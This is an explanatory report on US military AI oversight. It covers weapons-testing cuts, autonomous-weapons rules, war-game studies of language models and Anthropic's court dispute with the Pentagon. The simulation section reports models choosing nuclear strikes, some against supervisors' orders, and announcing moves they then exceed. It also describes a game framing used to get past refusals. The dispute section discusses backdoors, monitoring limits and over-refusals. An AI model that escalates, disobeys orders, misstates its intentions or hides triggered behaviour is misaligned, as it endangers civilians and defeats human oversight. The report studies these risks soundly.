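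GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. Its auditors drew on staffing data, documents and interviews, which are good evidence of lost capacity. It would take years to find out whether a particular defect got through as a result.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. DOT&E attributes this to a review that merged some entries and removed programmes that no longer met its criteria. GAO also found several causes, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop.

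### The annual reports

DOT&E's first annual report after the order covers the year to September 2025. Hegseth signed the order two-thirds of the way through that year, so the results mostly describe the office as it was before the order. DOT&E judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, about the same share as in the previous nine years. It found 4 of 11 systems effective in operational use, compared with 89 of 167 over those nine years, but with only 11 systems the difference could easily be due to chance.

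In 10 of 28 evaluations, DOT&E could not judge some aspect of performance because early use and early tests had produced too little data. This gap is the more troubling one for AI, which tends to reach users early and change often. DOT&E adds that measuring the risk of AI systems takes experts in software integration and data analysis, and that its cyber testers need to know more about AI-based attack and defence. It plans to study which skills the testing workforce has lost to recent cuts.

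DOT&E sent the report to Congress in March 2026. On 30 July it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. A Pentagon official justified the removal by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable in principle, since software can connect scattered details that few people would read together. But DOT&E had written these reports for the public, and in mid-August POGO could still open them on the Pentagon's site through their direct addresses. POGO has since published its own collection. Removing the links therefore does almost nothing to keep the reports from foreign intelligence services, but it makes them harder for congressional aides and reporters to find.

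Responsible Statecraft reports that officials under President Biden also tried to restrict the reports by marking them as controlled information, but gave up after a public backlash, and that the Trump administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. The proposed cut seems to conflict with the fiscal 2026 defence act, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. GAO has also asked whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to monitor fast-track and classified programmes. Congress could settle that in the next defence act, which negotiators were still working on when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

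### The review for autonomous weapons

DOT&E judges whether a weapon works. In a separate review, senior civilian and military leaders decide whether the armed forces may build and use a weapon that picks its own targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The leaders must approve such a weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it. Among other things, the weapon must comply with the law of war and have performed reliably under realistic conditions, according to a summary by the department.

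Several kinds of defensive weapon skip the senior review even though they fire on their own, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They include operator-supervised guns that shoot down missiles during a mass attack on a base, and systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The 2023 guidance added weapons that protect drones and robotic vehicles, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. One analyst told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot.

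The definition leaves out more AI than these exemptions do. Maven proposes targets and a person approves them, so it does not need the review, even if that person spends only a few seconds on each one. Planning software and chatbots do not need it either. The 2012 edition also excluded cyber systems and unarmed drones, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue of technical standards. A program that breaks into an enemy network on its own would therefore have been exempt, even if it cut off a hospital's power by mistake.

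Outsiders cannot tell how often the review takes place. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps the armed forces had built nothing that qualified, or perhaps they had described what they built as something else. The second possibility is hard to rule out while people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) discusses this disagreement in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

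### Why updates wear out a test

Testing an AI system thoroughly enough to trust it takes more trials than most people expect. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

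(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10 per cent. To claim that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 trials without a failure, or about 475 if one trial fails.

Even a 1 per cent failure rate may be too high, because it would mean ten failures an hour at the army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 frames from one drone flight are closer to one trial than to 300 because they share the same light, ground and weather.

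An update can invalidate all earlier test results, since the new version may fail where the old one did not. Maven's developers used to deliver a new version every 90 days. Testers who started again each time would need more than three failure-free trials every day to support the 1 per cent claim, and would finish only as the next version arrived. Ships and tanks also change during their service lives, but not so completely or so often.

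Testers can save effort by running stored data through the new version of a model and repeating only some of the live trials. Rerunning the data catches errors in situations they have already recorded. This approach works best when testers know exactly what the developer changed, which is harder to establish for a large commercial model than for a small image classifier.

Testers also need to know which version of an AI system produced which result. Since September 2026, Pentagon software teams have had to record the AI models, versions and important datasets that they use to write or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This rule covers AI as a programming tool, but a similar log for the AI inside a targeting system would let testers see how much of their old evidence still applied.

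### Speed as policy

The Pentagon's leaders want shorter approvals. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the department set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI down unless Congress wrote it into law. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in several areas, including test and evaluation, as "operational risks".

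The board cannot waive DOT&E's duty to oversee major programmes, because that duty is in statute. Directive 3000.09 and the manual on testing AI are the department's own rules, so on a plain reading the board could waive much of what they require. The May 2025 order made the same distinction when it told DOT&E to drop its non-statutory functions. Most of the testing rules specific to AI are not in statute, so they lack this protection.

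A presidential memorandum in June 2026 pushed the national security agencies in the same direction. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a call for closer partnerships with AI companies and orders to protect their models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Protecting models against theft and sabotage does not make them more accurate.

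In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that the rush exempts AI from standards that other dangerous technology has to meet. They cite MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. Engineers who follow it list the ways a system could cause harm and grade each by severity and likelihood. They then remove each hazard or, if they can't, reduce it. The greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

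Khlaaf and Myers West say nobody has publicly settled how much risk from AI is acceptable. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have taken over both jobs, and that these companies use words like "safety" and "red-teaming" more loosely than safety engineers do.

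They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is their most useful point for a military buyer. A classifier might make fewer mistakes overall than a tired analyst but make them all on the same type of civilian truck, and every unit using it would have the same flaw. Human performance still matters, though, because the realistic alternative to the software is that analyst. A buyer needs to know both how often the software is wrong on average and which cases it gets wrong.

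They are partly right about the exemption. Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support software, and the Pentagon's rules for testing AI leave out generative models for now. But the September 2026 software rules require much the same review for AI-written code as for human-written code, and a person must approve any change AI makes to safety-critical functions. The department is stricter about AI that writes software than about AI that advises commanders, probably because it already knew how to review code.

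### The cost of waiting

Supporters of faster deployment reply that delays also get people killed. In an invented example, one drone a month gets through to a base, and a new gun would stop half of them. Six more months of testing would let through three drones that the gun would have stopped. Reviewers who count only the harm the gun might do, and not those three attacks, will reach the wrong answer.

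Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a memorandum of 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval before the paperwork is complete. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is sensible for a gun with a new bracket, but for an AI system, someone has to decide whether a retrained model counts as a material change, and that may require a new test.

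The argument from delay is strongest when a system protects the same people who would suffer if it failed. Soldiers under drone attack may well prefer an imperfect gun to none. The argument is weaker for software that chooses targets in a city, where the attacker benefits from the speed and civilians suffer most of the harm from errors.

Testing can also continue after the armed forces start using a system, and DOT&E favours this to some extent. It wants to collect data from early operations and build diagnostics into software so that faults show up sooner. But performance is hard to measure in combat. After a strike, it may be impossible to establish what the target was, and targets that the software missed leave no record. Someone also has to collect the data and have the authority to withdraw the system if it performs badly. The 10 evaluations in which DOT&E had too little data suggest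 that early use does not produce this evidence by itself, and the office now has fewer staff to request it.

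## Language models in simulated international crises

The Pentagon's rules for testing AI do not yet cover language models, but academics have tested these models since 2024 by having them play out international crises. The researchers need no security clearance because they can use commercial models and invented wars, so crisis simulation is one of the few ways outsiders can study how AI might behave in a military role.

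### How a simulated crisis works

In these simulations, a researcher describes a crisis and tells a language model to play one of the countries or advise its leader. The model picks from a list of actions, which may run from concessions to nuclear war, and explains its choice. In longer games, a program works out the consequences and the next turn begins. The researcher ranks the actions by severity in advance and counts how often each model picks the severe ones. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described such a ranking in 1965 as an escalation ladder with 44 rungs.

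*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first of these experiments. According to a brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the researchers invented eight countries and had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as their governments. All five models escalated early on. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally took extreme actions, including nuclear strikes, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in when this happened.

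*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis over Taiwan that had no nuclear options. The researchers told the models to behave as much like humans as possible, but the models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a team at the think tank CSIS asked models for foreign-policy recommendations, which varied widely between models and depended on which country the model was advising.

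The problem persisted in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment with 12 of them, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's orders. Models built to reason at length before answering did no better.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The crises involved two invented countries, which he based loosely on the Cold War superpowers. One had more warheads and the other had a bigger army.

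In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They acted simultaneously. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

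At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level. The one game each model played against itself counts twice, once for each side.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Nuclear threat against cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
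| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game, and GPT-5.2 never did. To imitate technical failures and misunderstandings, the simulation sometimes moved a nuclear-level action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. It did this to two of GPT-5.2's actions, both nuclear options short of all-out war.

The models also played differently. Claude mostly did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and a tester who had seen only those games would have judged it restrained. It used nuclear weapons in only one of them and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in all eight games and won six.

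No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

### How much of this comes from the game

The rules explain part of the result, because they give a model that plays to win a good reason to use nuclear weapons. Each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain wins the game. Threats against cities have little effect until someone has used a nuclear weapon. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths do not affect who wins. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, without their scores, but they could see how territory shifted after each turn.

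Some of the scenarios also encourage escalation. One told the models that "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." This scenario also had a deadline, so GPT-5.2 may have reacted to the wording as well as the time limit. Payne acknowledges that his design can't fully separate the two effects.

The 95 per cent figure may also be slightly too high, because Payne counts everything from a certain rung upwards as tactical use, including two rungs that are threats in which no weapon is detonated. This probably makes little difference, since he mentions only three cases of a side making such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

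Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to a common reading of the study, arguing that games between models are evidence about models and only weak evidence of how human leaders would act. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and few records of those meetings end up in training data.

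*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Language models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, setting their own goals and describing their moves freely. The models avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the simulation led to nuclear use.

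League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the lack of a goal or the free choice of moves kept the first games calm. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying the two factors separately. These runs would take few resources and should be done before anyone claims that language models are warlike by nature.

### One question at a time

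In August 2026, CSIS and the data company Scale AI took a different approach with *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which had no opponent or sequence of turns. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and some of the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

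No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

This looks like a contradiction of Payne's 95 per cent, but his figure is a share of whole games, and an average game contained about 31 choices. If players chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently at each choice, the share of games with at least one use would be

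1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent.

Reaching 95 per cent would require a rate of about 9 per cent per choice. The length of the games therefore explains much of the gap, and the rest must come from differences in models, scenarios and rules. Even a low rate per answer can produce a high overall risk if a staff consults the software dozens of times in one crisis.

The models' answers also varied between runs. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. In Payne's study, each pair of rival models played only six games, spread over several scenarios, so some of the differences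 between the models may be due to chance.

### Wording, language and pretence

Jensen and colleagues added to some escalation questions that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by up to 8 percentage points for one model, DeepSeek, and had no significant effect on most of the others. The choice of country mattered more. Averaged over all models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and an adviser should account for them.

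Results from different studies are hard to combine because researchers define escalation differently. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, counts economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation. Coercive wording made all eight of its models escalate more, while an emphasis on norms strongly reduced escalation.

The language a model answers in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, the launch rate rose to 93 per cent when the model was told to write all its analysis in English, and was 37 per cent when it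 was told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent had to present the decision as a move in a board game. This is a weakness of the whole method, because a model that launches a strike in a game might refuse to help with a real plan, and the simulations would then overstate the danger. But an officer could also try to get around a refusal by describing a real plan as a game.

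A model may also recognise a historical scenario and repeat what happened. In Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. Such a model is of little use in a new crisis, and testing it on a famous past crisis will not show how it would behave in a new one.

### What a defence ministry could add

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists. His experiment doesn't test that role directly, since his models acted as leaders. Jensen and colleagues come closer because they asked models for recommendations, but real staff officers also write the list of options.

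Fixed menus hide what models would propose instead of the listed options. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 19 per cent of answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. A model that appears to oppose arms control when it can only answer yes or no may therefore support it with conditions.

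A ministry could test a language model on the work its staff actually do with it, since it knows which model they use and what instructions and documents they give it. It also has war plans that no public model has been trained on. It could give two groups of officers the same classified crisis scenario, one group with the model and one without, and compare the options each group gives the commander. The test would also show whether officers notice the model's bad suggestions.

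The same trial would supply the human baseline that most of this research lacks. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models', and Lamparth's comparison did not include nuclear weapons. Without a baseline, nobody can say whether a model that threatens nuclear war in a fifth of its answers is more reckless than the officers it would assist. People in war games are an imperfect standard, though, because games encourage action more than real crises do.

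League and Dawson list much the same needs: classified information, access to senior leaders, and copies of the models on the laboratory's own computers. Local copies would stop a developer from updating a model halfway through a study, but they would exclude the newest models, which may be the ones decision-makers use.

Payne cites no published test of this kind by a defence ministry, and neither do Jensen and colleagues or League and Dawson. A ministry may well have run one in secret, but it could still publish the number of runs, the model versions and how often the officers overruled the software.

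### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The wording of these promises differs in a way that matters for advisory software.

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. China's best-known commitment came in November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover the advice leading up to that decision.

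Even the broader promise would allow a model to summarise the intelligence and draft the list of options from which the president chooses. An officer could read through the model's work, and the government could then truthfully say that humans were involved.

Outsiders cannot check either promise. They would need access to a state's most secret systems, and the government could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Testing the model would not be enough either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no method can yet verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic escalatory decision. The promises still have some value because they give officers a reason to object if someone proposes to automate a launch decision, but a rival state planning for the worst cannot know whether anyone has objected.

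## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain because Anthropic would not allow the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without a human decision. Judges have since examined the contracts, the government's motives and the wording of two statutes. The lawsuits have dealt little with whether Claude is reliable enough for the uses Anthropic refused.

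### The contracts and their two limits

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed the company to support classified projects. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office, which took over Maven the following year, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

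Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. It permitted weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, as the conservative site RedState notes in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The two prohibitions had been in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon from the start, and the department had not treated them as a security problem.

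That changed in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The department wanted Anthropic to accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the department and its contractors use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

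### The ultimatum

On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it did not, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin points out that this second threat rested on the assumption that the company was essential to national security.

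Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company, even if it had nothing to do with defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

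Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Amodei is not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, and Lin's ruling does not explain how the layer works. Under the January strategy, any new supplier would normally have to accept the clause that Anthropic had refused. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns.

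### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while her case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court found that financial harm to one company was less serious than having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war.

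The courts' final rulings reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person", whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
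| Failure to follow required procedures | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless error |
| Outcome | Anthropic won, with a permanent injunction | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

The appeals judges said the rulings were compatible because the statutes differ. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, even if it does so with "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the second statute also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

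The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin relied on the insults in the official announcements and on Michael's memo, which repeatedly cited the company's public statements. The D.C. Circuit relied on timing, according to extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department kept trying to expand the relationship until the contract talks failed. The timing is a reasonable point about the decision to stop buying Claude, but it does less to explain why Hegseth told contractors to cut even their civilian ties with Anthropic, an order that the government conceded had no legal basis.

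The exclusion therefore still applies to Pentagon contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that the department gave itself until 30 September to end all activities involving the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018,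 though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

### The Pentagon's evidence

The department's written case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of back doors and of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

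Two Anthropic executives answered these claims in sworn declarations, and the government offered no evidence against their technical account. Once a Claude model is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and the model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before it replaces the old one. This helps testers because their results remain valid for the model in use until they approve its successor.

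The government then stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. It also conceded that Claude poses no greater technical risk than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic could have explained how Claude is deployed if an official had asked, but the company saw the reasons for its designation only after it sued.

The department still had a narrower concern, that Anthropic could train a hidden behaviour into a future model before delivering it. This is harder to dismiss, because ordinary tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Suppose that one prompt in a million triggers it. If testers try 3,000 prompts chosen at random from normal use, the chance that they hit the trigger even once is

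1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent.

But the department would face the same difficulty with any supplier. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and the same could be said of its replacements. Changing suppliers reduces this risk only if the new supplier is more trustworthy. The government's lawyer did make trust the main issue, citing an "increasingly hostile posture" in the negotiations, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Yet the department never identified any attempt by Anthropic at sabotage, and it did not claim to have found malicious changes in its own audit for them.

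The government did have evidence of refusals. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had turned down some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. The best-documented case involves a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 its staff used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit counted such refusals against Anthropic even though the company had since resolved them.

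Past refusals by a commercial model are weak evidence of how often Claude Gov would refuse a soldier. The department could have measured that rate, since it had the model, the tasks and a testing routine. Before approving a new Claude model, the department's testers already try prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those of other models and of people. If Claude had refused none of 3,000 varied and independent military prompts, they could have been 95 per cent confident that the refusal rate was below 0.1 per cent. They could also have given the same prompts to OpenAI's model. The record behind the designation mentions neither a refusal rate nor the department's own tests of Claude.

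The final piece of evidence was a remark to a software vendor in which, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState reports that press articles Anthropic filed in court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. According to Steptoe's summary, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Lin found no record of what the executive was worried about, and noted that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. If the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, the remark was the kind of warning a customer should want.

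### What the maker can see

Anthropic's safeguards monitor the commercial version of Claude for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, and the monitor cannot stop the model from doing anything. Anthropic supplies the model and responds to feedback and requests from the department. It otherwise knows only what the department or its contractors choose to share about Claude's performance there.

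Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits and could not have seen the department break them, so the limits depended on the department's honesty. If an office had used Claude to track millions of Americans, the company would have found out from a whistleblower or a newspaper, if at all. The limits would still have had some effect, since government lawyers read contracts and officials might hesitate to breach one.

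Failures are also harder for a developer to detect on a classified network. Anthropic's head of public sector said that, apart from the dispute over limits, government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. This praise is weak evidence of quality, because customers can't report errors they haven't noticed.

The Pentagon's case was mostly about Claude refusing to work, while Anthropic was more worried about Claude making mistakes. Users notice a refusal immediately, but a wrong summary of an intercepted phone call looks just like a correct one, and an analyst will find the mistake only by going back to the recording. On a classified network, only department staff and contractors with the time to check would see such mistakes.

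Department staff would therefore have to sample Claude's answers, compare them with the source material and record which model version produced each error, as a developer does for its commercial customers. They would also need permission to tell Anthropic's engineers enough about a failure for them to reproduce it. Anthropic's facility clearance makes such reporting possible but does not entitle the company to the information.

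### Anthropic's evidence

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer has such knowledge because it has seen its models fail in training and in millions of commercial uses, and it knows they become riskier when they act without supervision.

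Anthropic lacks the armed forces' data and test ranges, however, so it cannot say how often Claude would confuse a fuel lorry with a missile launcher in a particular region. Lin's account of the negotiations includes no error rates for Claude as part of a weapon. Without them, the company's position was an informed engineering judgment that justified caution but could not establish how far Claude fell short.

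The Pentagon could have tested the claim without using real weapons. In a simulation, Claude and experienced officers could each have chosen which objects to attack, using sensor recordings from past operations in which investigators later established what each object was. Testers could then have compared how many civilian objects each chose and checked whether Claude's mistakes clustered on one type of vehicle. Lin's ruling describes tests of Claude's answers to prompts but no test in which Claude chose targets. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, would have required realistic tests anyway before such a weapon was fielded.

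Even a good test would not have ended the argument, because the two sides would still have had to agree on an acceptable error rate. They could have written that rate into the contract and let the limit on autonomous weapons lapse once an independent tester found that a model met it. That would have given Anthropic a reason to share what it knew about failures and the Pentagon a reason to run the test. It would also have answered the objection that a supplier can keep a technical limit in place after the technology has improved.

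Anthropic's main objection on surveillance was that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law did not foresee. A perfectly accurate model would make that problem worse. The company also said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Testers could check this second concern by giving Claude a narrow search in a database of invented people and counting the irrelevant files it opened.

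### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that if a supplier can forbid lawful uses of a system commanders rely on, it shares in military decisions without being accountable for them. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin describes this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer facing an incoming attack could reasonably see the call as a dangerous delay.

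A supplier's terms can also change. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on.

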